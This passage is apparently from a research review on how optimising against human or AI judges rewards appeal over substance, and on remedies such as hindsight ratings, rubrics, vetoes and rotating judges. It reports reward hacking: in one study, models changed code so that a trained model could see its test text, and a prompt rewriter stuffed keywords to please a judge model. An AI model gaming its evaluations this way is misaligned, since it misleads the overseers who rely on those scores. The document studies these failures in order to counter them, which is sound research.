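Some of a model's preferences resemble people's. In the Flickr study, both people and GPT-4o favoured birds, flowers and landscapes over people sitting in ordinary rooms. Models may also inherit narrow standards of beauty. *Erasing ‘Ugly’ from the Internet* (2025) examines nearly 6,000 pictures that generators made from prompts about beauty. Of these, 86.5% showed people with lighter skin, and raters placed 74% in a younger age group. The study covered generators rather than judges, but a judge trained on similar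 material could well favour the same faces, and a selection loop would then amplify the bias.

Models also add preferences of their own. GPT-4o has a habit, which no person shares, of choosing the second photograph in a third of all pairs. It also favoured vivid colours and action in photographs that people did not find especially interesting. In one pair, it consistently chose a metal sculpture of an insect over a bird, while all five people chose the bird. Abdullahu and Grabner suggest that people may not have looked closely enough to notice that the insect was a sculpture, in which case the model was responding to something of substance that they had missed.

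GPT-4o also repeats itself. In *Cultural Alien Sampler* (Artiles, Yakura and colleagues, 2025), it suggested concepts for an AI artist to combine into pictures. On average, 59% of its concepts also appeared in its other runs, far more than for art students doing the same task. When it could suggest anything instead of choosing from a list, the share rose to 74%, and its suggestions stopped reaching new areas after about 25 of 200 generations.

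Artiles and colleagues got more variety from two much smaller models. One estimated which concepts go well together in a painting, and the other how typical a combination was of individual artists' work. Their method chose combinations that scored high on the first and low on the second. In blind comparisons, people found its pictures more harmonious than GPT-4o's but not significantly more original. As with AI-written stories, such comparisons can't reveal repetition.

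AI judges seem to lack boredom more than anything else. In the rebuilt Picbreeder, every session began with a fresh copy of the model, which had no memory of the foxes in earlier sessions. A sample of the archive gave it some information about what others had published, but it still published near copies. A person who had seen a hundred foxes would probably have tired of them and tried something else.

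AI judges also don't differ from one another as people do, and instructions to answer as different people do not always change this. Abdullahu and Grabner told GPT-4o to answer as a man or a woman, from North America or Africa, and from a younger or an older age group. All eight versions made the same choices on the 116 pairs where the order of the photographs did not affect GPT-4o's answers. The personality traits had more effect on Gemini, perhaps because telling a model to search for lemon yellow is much more specific than telling it to answer as a woman of 50.

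Finally, a model has no experience of living with what it picks. It may still have learned something about substance from the reviews, diaries and criticism in its training text, where people look back on things they have known for years. It could therefore judge substance better than a reward model trained on choices made in seconds. A direct test would be to have a model predict which of a person's picks they will still want on the wall after a month, then ask the person once the month is over.

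## How can exploited interest be told apart from real value?

Asking someone after a month whether they still want a picture on the wall is a fair test only if the later answer should count for more than the first click. Not everyone would agree that it should. The person liked the picture and chose it freely, so it isn't obvious what would make the choice a mistake.

### The case for taking choices at face value

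Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach known as *revealed preference*. On this view, someone who has a novel and a phone within reach and spends the evening on the phone must have wanted the phone more that evening. They may say they wish they had read the novel, but saying so takes no effort, whereas they gave up an evening to be on the phone. An outsider who thinks they chose badly may have different tastes. When Twitter users said they did not want the political tweets that the algorithm picked, a defender of revealed preference could reply that their behaviour was better evidence than their survey answers.

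This is a good reason to be wary of critics who look down on popular things, such as stories that readers enjoy and also call kitsch. The principle helps less when a person's own choices conflict. Someone who hangs a gaudy picture in January and takes it down in March has revealed two preferences, and the principle doesn't determine which one should count.

The strict version also has trouble with addiction. If people always choose what is best for them, an addict must be better off with the drug. Few people would assume that 18-year-olds who start a lifelong addiction have correctly judged that it will maximise their wellbeing. *Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) quotes the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, who think a policymaker should know whether such a judgement is correct.

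The ornithologist Richard Prum defends liking in another way, by arguing that beauty needs no further function. In *Coevolutionary aesthetics in human and biotic artworlds*, he returns to Darwin's idea that animals have a "taste for the beautiful" that can drive evolution by itself. Many biologists instead explain an ornament such as the peacock's tail as a sign of health, since it uses a lot of the male's energy and makes him easier for predators to spot. *The Peacock Fallacy* summarises this view.

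The mechanism works because offspring can inherit both an ornament and a taste for it. A female who prefers long tails mates with a long-tailed male, and their young tend to inherit genes for both the tail and the preference. When other females also choose long tails, these genes spread together, even if tail length is unrelated to health. Prum proposes that biologists accept this process, called the Lande–Kirkpatrick model, as the null hypothesis until they have evidence that an ornament signals quality. Davis and Arnocky (2022), in *Darwin Versus Wallace*, think the model may help explain why the evidence linking attractive traits to health is so mixed.

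Prum extends the argument to human art. According to a commentary from the radio station KSMU (2017), people's tastes shape art, and art changes their tastes in turn. In The World's *Decoding nature's most elaborate mating dances* (2018), Prum gives the example of Mozart, whose symphonies changed what audiences thought music could be.

If this is right, a change in taste is not in itself a sign of exploitation. A listener who has learned from Mozart to want more from a symphony has lost nothing. But Prum's account applies equally well to a viewer who has learned from a video feed to want a cut every two seconds. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know how much each person later values what they now choose. This test is compatible with Prum's view because it doesn't require beauty to serve a purpose.

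### When choices stop tracking needs

Lehman accepts that people's choices are a good guide to their needs in surroundings like those in which our instincts evolved. Choices become a less reliable guide when engineers can make things attractive without making them satisfying. For example, a lonely person may find scrolling through a feed soothing but be just as lonely afterwards. If designers can create preferences this way, including harmful ones, a choice may reflect the design more than the person.

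Lehman built a small simulation to show how this could happen. An agent explores an 8-by-8 grid, where some cells satisfy one of its five needs. These come from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, which starts with physical needs such as food, followed by safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualisation, or realising one's potential. The agent attends to its lowest unmet need and goes to the most attractive cell it knows for that need. It stays there until the need is fully met or a lower one is no longer met.

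A cell's attractiveness and the rate at which it satisfies a need are separate numbers. Each need ranges from 0 to 100 and falls by 1 at every step, and a cell with replenishment rate $r$ adds $7r$, so the need changes by

$$7r - 1 \text{ per step}$$

An ordinary cell, with $r = 1$, fills an empty need in about 17 steps. A cell with $r = 0.25$ would take 133 steps, but even a full supply of food lasts only 100. If the most attractive source of belonging has this low rate, the agent has to leave for food before its need for belonging is full. Once it has eaten, it goes back to the same cell, so it spends a lot of time seeking belonging and has little left for esteem or self-actualisation.

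Lehman then used an evolutionary algorithm to redesign the grid, starting from cells that satisfied the agent well. When the algorithm selected for engagement, engagement and the number of needs met both rose at first. Later, the search found grids full of attractive cells that barely satisfied the agent, and the number of needs met fell. Grids selected for engagement met 2.38 of the five needs on average, compared with 3.40 for grids selected directly for meeting needs.

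As in the two-selves model of feeds, longer use can go with less benefit. But the simulation can't show that people are like the agent. Lehman assumed that needs are separate from choices, which a defender of revealed preference disputes. The agent also never learns that a cell is unsatisfying, whereas a person who keeps feeling lonely after scrolling might phone a friend instead. Lehman doesn't claim that Maslow's hierarchy is literally true, and points out that researchers disagree about what human flourishing is. We have to test a particular feed or picture generator on people to find out whether it works like the bad grids.

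### Five tests and how they can mislead

The most direct test is to ask the same person again later. If they still like what they picked, their first response was a good guide. But a lower rating doesn't always mean exploitation, because people pick things partly on a passing mood. Suppose half of the variation in first ratings comes from mood. The highest-rated of 15 pictures would then average 1.74 standard deviations above the mean on the first rating, but only 0.87 when the same person rated it again in a different mood. This drop, called regression to the mean, would happen even if the picture were as good as the person thought on an average day.

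Researchers can avoid the error by having people rate their picks again soon afterwards and using the second rating as the starting point. They also need to track the ratings of some pictures that the search did not produce, since people may tire of anything they see every day for a month.

Giving people more information can reveal a problem quickly. Readers who learn that the statistics in a persuasive answer were invented will probably think less of the answer, and they should. They may also think less of a poem after learning that a computer wrote it. Some people value poems as messages from another person, so this information matters to them, but for others it may only trigger a prejudice. It would be best to decide which facts are relevant before seeing how they change the ratings.

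Judges who did not steer the search can show whether it has adapted to one group's quirks. But they can't detect a weakness that everyone shares. For example, a new brood of gull chicks would also peck at Tinbergen's striped rod.

Even a fresh judge can share the generator's quirks. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) compared one-page research proposals for eight projects, each with one proposal by a person and three by AI models. AI reviewers scored the AI-written proposals about a point higher than the human ones, but the human panel preferred the human proposal in five of the eight projects. Eight projects are too few to show who writes better proposals, but the result is a reason not to rely on one language model as an independent check on another.

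Experts notice things that other judges miss, such as a borrowed melody or a flaw in a proof. But they have also seen far more examples than most people, so they may tire of a style that others still have good reason to enjoy. Expertise also helps less when there is nothing to check. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared AI-generated research ideas without knowing their source. The highest-ranked systems wrote long, structured proposals with formulas and detailed algorithms, which may be real substance or only look like it. In small trials with four experts per field, pairs of experts agreed 54% of the time in biology and 56% in physics.

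The best evidence that something people use has real value is often what happens when they use it. A bridge design should produce a bridge that stays up, and a research idea should lead to good research. But this test is slow and expensive, and it only works for things with a clear purpose, which a picture may not have. Research ideas are a good test case because two related studies had experts judge the same ideas before and after other researchers carried them out.

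### Research ideas before anyone has tried them

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, to write one research idea each. For comparison, they had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics. Removing near-duplicates left only about 200 per topic. They then had the model compare the remaining ideas in pairs and pick the one more likely to lead to an accepted paper, and used the highest-ranked ideas in the study.

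A language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and 79 expert reviewers rated them without knowing where they came from. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas also scored higher for excitement in some analyses, and slightly but not significantly lower for feasibility.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the human researchers. Most of them came up with an idea on the spot, spent about five and a half hours on it, and on average ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas, so it was fairly ordinary for them. The AI ideas had already won a competition against many others. The AI proposals were also longer, even after the rewriting, at about 1,190 words against 900.

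The reviewers seem to have cared more about how interesting an idea was than about whether it could be done. Their overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and only 0.10 with feasibility. They also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed with the classification 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and 72% for papers at a major AI conference.

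### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study, 24 by the AI and 19 by people. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from one of them. They spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details, such as which dataset to use, but not the method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing which ideas were the AI's.

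| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before → after | Change | AI ideas, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores, but this final difference is not statistically significant if we count each project once. The AI ideas' early advantage disappeared, but it is unclear whether the human ideas were better.

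Some reviewers' comments show how an idea can lose its appeal. Reviewers of the written ideas often assumed that the experiments would succeed. One AI idea proposed having native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. Recruiting these raters was too expensive, so the researcher who carried out the idea used a language model instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. A language model can easily add an ambitious study to a proposal, while a person who has run one knows how much work it takes. Another AI idea relied on a dataset that did not exist.

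### What else could explain the drop

Regression to the mean could explain part of this difference. The 24 AI ideas started with an average expected effectiveness score of 6.00, compared with about 5.5 for AI ideas in the first study. The 19 human ideas started at 4.83, slightly below the human average of 5.10. If these differences were pure luck, new reviewers would have lowered the AI scores by about 0.5 points and raised the human scores by about 0.3, even without any experiments. This would account for 0.8 of the 1.8 points by which the AI ideas' change in effectiveness was worse than the human ideas', leaving about 1 point that needs another explanation.

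Differences between the researchers who carried out the ideas probably don't explain the rest of the drop. Those with AI ideas worked fewer hours (94 against 113), but reviewers rated their code as equally good and their projects as equally faithful to the original ideas. Human ratings were replaced with automatic ones for six AI ideas and no human ideas, but leaving out those six made the AI ideas' drop slightly larger. Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish, which could have unbalanced the groups, though Si and colleagues report that nearly all of them left for personal reasons.

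The reviewers may also have been poor at predicting outcomes for any kind of idea. Overall scores before and after the experiments had a correlation of −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ideas. For excitement about the AI ideas, the correlation was −0.32, but with only 24 ideas, a correlation has to be about 0.40 away from zero to be statistically significant. Noisy ratings also make correlations look weaker than they are. Still, there is little sign that reviewers could tell from a proposal which projects would turn out well. If they couldn't, $\beta_S$ in the two-trait selection equation is close to zero, and choosing ideas by such ratings would raise appeal but do little for substance.

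The gap between appeal and outcome is clear, but the studies can't show that selection caused it. The AI ideas had gone through a competition judged by a language model, which may have favoured proposals that merely sounded publishable. But the AI ideas may have already sounded better than they were before the competition. Carrying out some randomly chosen AI ideas alongside the winners would distinguish between these explanations.

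### Newer models and automatic experiments

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models may well generate better ideas. Nobody seems to have repeated both studies with human researchers and a newer model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (October 2026) still uses the 2025 scores.

The closest thing to an update is *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which automated the process. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, proposed ideas for training language models, turned them into code and tested them. After each round, the models saw the results and suggested new ideas. Within ten rounds, this search found a way to raise a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best solution from a Stanford class (68.8%). On a second task, it cut the time needed to train a small language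 model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

So newer models can produce ideas that work, at least when experiments filter out the bad ones. No experts rated the ideas before the experiments, so the study doesn't show whether the newer models' ideas still sound better than they are.

The outcome test can also be exploited. The second task measured how well the trained model predicted the next piece of text. During development, models several times changed the code in a way that gave the trained model access to the text it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues had to rewrite the final test to prevent this. Still, a good benchmark result is usually better evidence of real value than a reviewer's hunch.

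The result of carrying out an idea also depends on the skill of whoever does it, as *IdeaScientist* (2026) notes. *Scientist World* (2026) dealt with this problem by having the same AI system carry out every idea. The paper compared ideas from three versions of one model on ten research problems, and the trained versions' ideas led to better results on average than the untrained version's. The same design could compare human and AI ideas, although an AI system might be better at carrying out AI ideas.

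### How stable are people's judgements?

All of these tests except the last compare one judgement with another, so they depend on people having fairly stable views. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, and explained their choice by differences that did not exist.

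*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested for a related effect, *choice blindness*, in the kind of comparison that developers use to train reward models. Each of 50 people compared 20 pairs of AI answers and explained some of their choices. Four times per person, the page that asked for an explanation presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People explicitly objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected at all.

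In one case, a participant chose an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant was then shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

But the figure of 91% undetected swaps overstates people's confusion. Only 21% of the explanations clearly drew on the swapped answer. Another 34.5% fitted the answer the person really chose, so some part of the original judgement had survived, and most of the rest were too vague to classify. Some people may also have noticed the swap and not bothered to object. Because the swap came after the choice, it shows that people have a poor grasp of what they chose and why, but not that the choice was arbitrary.

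Wu did not train reward models on these people's answers. In a separate experiment, he took an existing set of about 160,000 comparisons, reversed some of them at random, and trained reward models on the result. Reversing a share $s$ of the labels changes the recorded probability that one answer beats another from $p$ to

$$p' = s + (1 - 2s)\,p$$

If people prefer an answer 75% of the time, reversing 10% of the labels lowers this to 70%, and reversing 30% lowers it to 60%. The better answer still wins most comparisons as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed, but the difference in scores between the two answers shrinks.

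The experiment roughly followed this pattern. With 30% of the labels reversed, the smaller of two reward models picked the preferred answer only 4.5 percentage points less often than before. But the average difference in its scores halved when only about 16% of the labels were reversed. For the larger model, this happened at about 33%. In RLHF, halving every score has the same effect as doubling the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so random errors mainly weaken training.

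Errors are more harmful when they follow a pattern. Reversing the 30% of comparisons in which the two answers had the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the clearest winners left it largely intact. People are probably least certain about close comparisons, so real mistakes may be concentrated there. When half of all labels were reversed, the labels contained no information about what people preferred, but the smaller model still tended to score longer answers higher. Using this model to choose the best of 64 answers was no better than choosing at random, although the winners' scores kept rising as the model had more answers to choose from.

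Choice blindness also affects the first of the five tests, asking people again later. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people were misled about which face they had preferred and carried the false preference into later choices. Someone may therefore keep liking a picture partly because they believe they chose it. A study that asks people about their pictures after a month should avoid reminding them which ones they picked, and should include a few they wrongly believe they picked.

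## Which changes to the selection loop reduce exploitation, and what do they cost?

Asking people about their picks a month later can reveal exploitation, but by then the search has already favoured the wrong things. So researchers have tried changing the selection loop, starting with what the judge sees.

### Showing judges the case against

People might catch more of a language model's mistakes if they also saw arguments against its answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with 125 high-school graduates and questions from a difficult engineering entrance exam. Most participants could follow an explanation but could not solve the problem themselves. Each judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct verdict. The five groups of 25 differed in what they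 saw alongside the answers:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Compared with no explanation, a one-sided argument made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Arguments for and against made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Palod and colleagues say only this format improved both figures, but in their table the summary did too, by less. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap as large as the 11 points between the one-sided and two-sided formats in wrong answers accepted would arise by chance about one time in eight.

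Seeing both sides may also make some people less accurate. Participants who said they already knew the answer were correct 61.5% of the time when shown arguments for and against, compared with 80.0% when shown no explanation. This group was probably small, but a good objection could plausibly lead someone to abandon a correct view.

People also found the one-sided argument helpful more often (83.0%, against 72.4%). A loop that chose explanations by how helpful they seemed would therefore bring back the format that misled people most. The model that wrote the objections was also not being trained to win approval. A model trained that way might learn to raise weak objections to its own answers, so having a separate model write them would be safer.

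### Asking after the consequences

Someone who rates advice immediately is partly predicting how it will turn out, and the adviser can make that prediction more optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed the need to predict. They trained chatbots to advise customers choosing among three products. Each customer had a requirement, such as an 8K screen, and could learn about the products' features only from the chatbot.

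A language model played the customer during training. In the ordinary method, it compared conversations right after deciding what to buy. In the *hindsight* method, it first learned how the purchase had turned out, for example whether the television really had an 8K screen. Then 200 people tried chatbots trained in these two ways:

| Result with real people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
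|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

In the last row, buying nothing counts as 0, buying a product that fails the requirement as −1, and buying the cheapest suitable product as 1. People advised by the first chatbot would therefore have done better on average by buying nothing, although they were just as satisfied at first. The hindsight method made the advice much better in substance and almost no less appealing.

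Hindsight helps because nothing the chatbot says can change the outcome the customer later sees. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation of the outcome would work, since the chatbot would still gain nothing from false promises.

This is the best human evidence for any of these changes, but shopping for an 8K screen is an easy case because the researchers had a table of every product's true features. No such table exists for which pictures someone will still like after a month. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations.

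The alternative is to wait for real consequences. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a conversation with a chatbot, then prompts them again when a related email suggests they may have acted on it. Eight people used it for two weeks. Of their 182 conversations, 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

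Trust ratings changed in 40 of the 71 pairs and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, and one of them then explained that the policy had been repealed. The statistical evidence is thin, because trust was the only one of five qualities that changed significantly ($p = 0.045$), and one such result in five tests is not very surprising.

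Delayed ratings are also expensive. Participants earned $40 to $100 each, or roughly $4.50 to $11 per pair of ratings, whereas the contractors who compared Christiano and colleagues' video clips needed only a few seconds per answer. The extension also has to read people's email, and it does not record what they do on their phones. Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not train a model on the delayed ratings, so it is unknown whether such a small and incomplete supply would be enough to train one.

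### Separate questions in place of one score

When a judge gives a picture a single score, beautiful lighting can make up for a missing object. Asking separate questions, often called a *rubric*, makes the missing object visible. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, developed a way to write the questions automatically. A model that handles both pictures and text looks at 256 pairs of pictures along with people's choices, explains each choice, and turns the explanations into general criteria. For each criterion $j$, a judge model estimates the probability $s_j$ that picture $y$ meets it, given the prompt $x$. The picture's score is the weighted sum

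$$\sum_j w_j\, s_j(x,y)$$

A regression finds the weights that best reproduce people's choices and drops criteria that add little. The program then finds pairs it still ranks wrongly, writes new criteria to cover them, and repeats.

Kao and colleagues used the rubric to tune an image generator, and compared this with tuning on HPSv3, a newer version of the preference model HPS. On UniGenBench++, a test of how well pictures follow short prompts, tuning on HPSv3 lowered the generator's score from 61.0 to 58.8, while tuning on the rubric raised it to 62.7. On another test, TIIF, HPSv3 raised the score from 65.3 to 68.8, and the rubric raised it to 71.6. When given a prompt for only a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, the generator tuned on HPSv3 added a person, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score.

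When 30 people chose among pictures from four versions of the generator, they picked the rubric-tuned version's 44.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. However, the test used only 20 prompts.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Kao and colleagues started from an earlier way of writing rules and added their changes one at a time. Agreement with people's choices on an unfamiliar set of pictures rose from 59.1% to 62.5%, and most of the gain came from choosing better examples to learn criteria from. The regression added only 0.1 points, and requiring positive weights added 0.9. Further rounds using random pairs added 0.2, using pairs the method had ranked wrongly added another 1.0, and starting from a more varied set of pairs added 1.2.

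The rubric misses part of what people like. With the smallest judge model, it predicted 63.9% of people's choices on HPSv3's own test data, compared with 74.0% for HPSv3. Some of the difference may come from people's weakness for glossy pictures, which the rubric is better off ignoring, but some may come from taste that nobody can put into words, which was the reason for using human judges.

### Adding penalties for known tricks

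A rubric can also supplement a preference model instead of replacing it. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a preference model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare pictures from different generators. When they tuned a generator on this model alone, the pictures' scores kept rising while their quality levelled off and then fell.

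They therefore added a *faithfulness* score, the share of the prompt's requirements that a judge model found in the picture. This gave the generator a new target to exploit. One prompt was for children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The generator drew the steam, but also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Ban and colleagues suggest that such additions make the requested things easier to recognise.

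A third score, the *constraint* score, penalises unrequested additions. Applying it to every prompt also removed harmless background detail, so Ban and colleagues limited it to prompts that must be followed strictly.

Finally, they inspected 205 of the tuned generator's failures and found two recurring tricks: adding garbled text, and making pictures look like photographs when the prompt asked for another style. They built a detector for each and used it as a veto. If $z$ is a picture's preference score relative to the average, and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds a trick and 0 otherwise, the score becomes

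$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

A picture with garbled text can no longer gain from being attractive, but a picture without it earns no bonus. The table shows how often two AI judges preferred the tuned generator's pictures to the original's:

| Training signal | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% |
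| The same, with constraints on strict prompts | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, with vetoes | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two generators | 66.0% | 57.2% |

How the score used the detectors mattered more than whether it used them. When Ban and colleagues rewarded pictures for passing the detectors instead of vetoing those that failed, the win rate with Gemini as judge dropped from 63.5% to 52.6%. Applying the vetoes to every prompt, including those for which a photographic look was fine, also lowered the win rate, to 55.9%. Applying the constraint score to every prompt lowered it less (60.5% instead of 64.2%).

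The vetoes did not clearly raise the overall win rate, but they changed why the generator won. Clean text accounted for 9% of its wins with the vetoes and 3% without them. Another limitation is that someone has to notice a trick before building a detector for it.

Training the preference model on more comparisons also raised the win rate, from 53.7% with 10,000 comparisons to 60.7% with 100,000 and 64.2% with the full set. Ban and colleagues ran each setting only once and kept the best of five saved versions according to Gemini, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

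Real people also preferred the tuned generator in live votes on Arena, where its rating rose from about 1,133 to 1,202, which corresponds to beating the original about 60% of the time. But these votes came from the same website as the training votes, so they can't reveal a weakness that the voters share. The thumbs ratings in GPT-4o's trial had the same limitation.

### Changing the judges

A search with a single judge can adapt to that judge's biases. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program rewrote prompts to get better scores from a judge model that favoured certain keywords. The program learned to start every explanation with a stock introduction full of those keywords. The argument for using several judges is that another judge might have given this introduction no credit.

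But if different judges score different candidates, a candidate can win because it happened to get a lenient one. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, measured this cost by having five language models judge one another's answers. One of them, Qwen, tied itself for first place, although the panel as a whole ranked it last. The researchers then compared ways of spending five judgements per question, and checked how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice:

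| Who judged | Different winner |
|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% |
| A random judge each time | 33% |
| All five judges on the same answer | 27% |
| Each judge in turn | 20% |

Taking turns works best because lenient and strict judges cancel out when each scores an equal share of the answers, and because the same number of judgements covers more answers than if all five judges scored each one. It requires no more judgements than using one judge, but it does require control over who judges what. A website where visitors judge whatever they like is closer to the random arrangement. Zhu and colleagues tested turn-taking for ranking finished models, not for training them. During training, a model could adapt to all five judges over time.

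Neither rotation nor averaging removes errors that the judges share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show this with a standard formula. If each of $J$ judges makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, five judges reduce the variance to 60% of one judge's, and a hundred reduce it only to 50.5%, at a hundred times the cost. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal the shared part. If every judge overrates confident answers by the same amount, the scores look exactly as they would if confident answers were better.

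*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems, with rewards based on other models' judgements. Using a panel of judges instead of one made the reward rise more smoothly, but accuracy still improved at first and then fell while the reward kept rising. This seems to have happened mainly because the judges shared errors.

Developers can also collect new judgements as the generator changes. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this over four rounds. In each round, they collected comparisons of the latest model's answers, trained a new reward model on them, and used it to train the language model. A larger reward model made the comparisons in place of human raters, so its scores could serve as the "true" measure of the answers' quality.

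In the first round, this true score collapsed when training moved the language model far from its starting point. By the fourth round it held up much better, because the reward model had learned from the kinds of answers that training produced. But the gains faded after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

The most effective version kept all the old comparisons, so each new reward model took more compute to train. It also restarted the language model from its original state every round. This was safer than continuing from the latest version, which often could not recover once it had gone wrong, but restarting discards what the model has learned.

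The experiment could not test whether new comparisons help when the weakness is in the raters themselves, because the stand-in judge's preferences counted as correct by definition.

### Pushing less hard

All the changes so far require the developer to have some idea of how to get better judgements. A developer who has no such idea can still limit how far the search exploits the existing judgements.

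The simplest way to limit exploitation is to stop early. In Ba and colleagues' experiment with the picture-matching score CLIP, stopping at 200 steps instead of 400 would have avoided nearly all the loss in predicted human preference, but it would also have given up more than half of the gain in CLIP's score. A developer also needs a second measure, not used in training, to know when to stop.

Penalties for moving away from the starting model work more gradually, but they apply regardless of why an answer scores well. A penalty that limits flattery would limit correct answers just as much if those scored higher. Mixing real data into retraining has the same drawback. The penalties can also fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed.

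*Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (Hwang, Kim and Sung, 2025) describes a program that searches for starting noise that produces a high-scoring picture. Without a limit, the search tends to find noise with patterns that real random noise would not have, and the pictures look less realistic. The program limits the search without retraining the generator.

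Hwang and colleagues penalise noise for differing from true random noise in the averages of its values, their squares and higher powers, and in how strongly it varies at different frequencies. They report that the pictures stayed realistic and scored better for beauty and for matching the prompt than with earlier penalties. The penalty keeps the search among pictures that the generator would ordinarily draw. The search can still select the glossiest of those, and it misses any better pictures that the penalty rules out.

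*Quality-diversity* methods limit the competition between candidates instead. They divide candidates into niches, such as kinds of object, and keep the best candidate in each niche rather than one overall winner. This could help when errors are rare but enormous. Dividing the 10,000 artifacts in the earlier example into 100 random niches would produce 100 winners with an average substance of 2.27, rather than one winner with 0.00. If the errors followed a bell curve, though, the same division would lower the winners' average substance from 2.31 to 1.50.

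This protection wears off if the search continues within each niche. Nguyen and colleagues' search for fooling images used a quality-diversity method with one niche for each class, and it still produced images that fooled the classifier for most classes. Niches are also hard to combine with human judges, since someone who tires after 20 screens can't compare candidates in a thousand niches.

### Which problems each change can solve

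None of these experiments measured supernormal stimuli, shallow artifacts and quirks of particular judges side by side, so the following comparison is partly inference:

| Change | Supernormal stimuli | Shallow artifacts | One set of judges' quirks | What the search may exploit next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for and against | Unlikely to help | Helps if the flaw is open to argument | Unlikely to help | Weak objections |
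| Hindsight ratings | Help if the attraction leads to regret | Help most | Help little | Effects that appear after the rating |
| Rubrics and vetoes | Help if someone lists the feature | Help with listed flaws | Help with known quirks | Anything not listed |
| Several or rotating judges | Don't help if all share the response | Help little | Help most | Errors the judges share |
| New comparisons each round | Help little | Help little | Help with a reward model's quirks | Weaknesses in the raters |
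| Early stopping and distance limits | Limit the exaggeration | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | The same weakness, more slowly |
| Niches | Help little in a long search | Help little in a long search | Help little in a long search | The same weakness in every niche |

Rewarding pictures for passing a detector is the clearest case of moving exploitation to a new target. It removed most of the gain, whereas using the same detectors to veto pictures preserved it. The faithfulness score and the wooden horse are a milder case, because the pictures still improved overall. Similarly, ranking tweets by what people said they wanted reduced anger but also hid opposing views.

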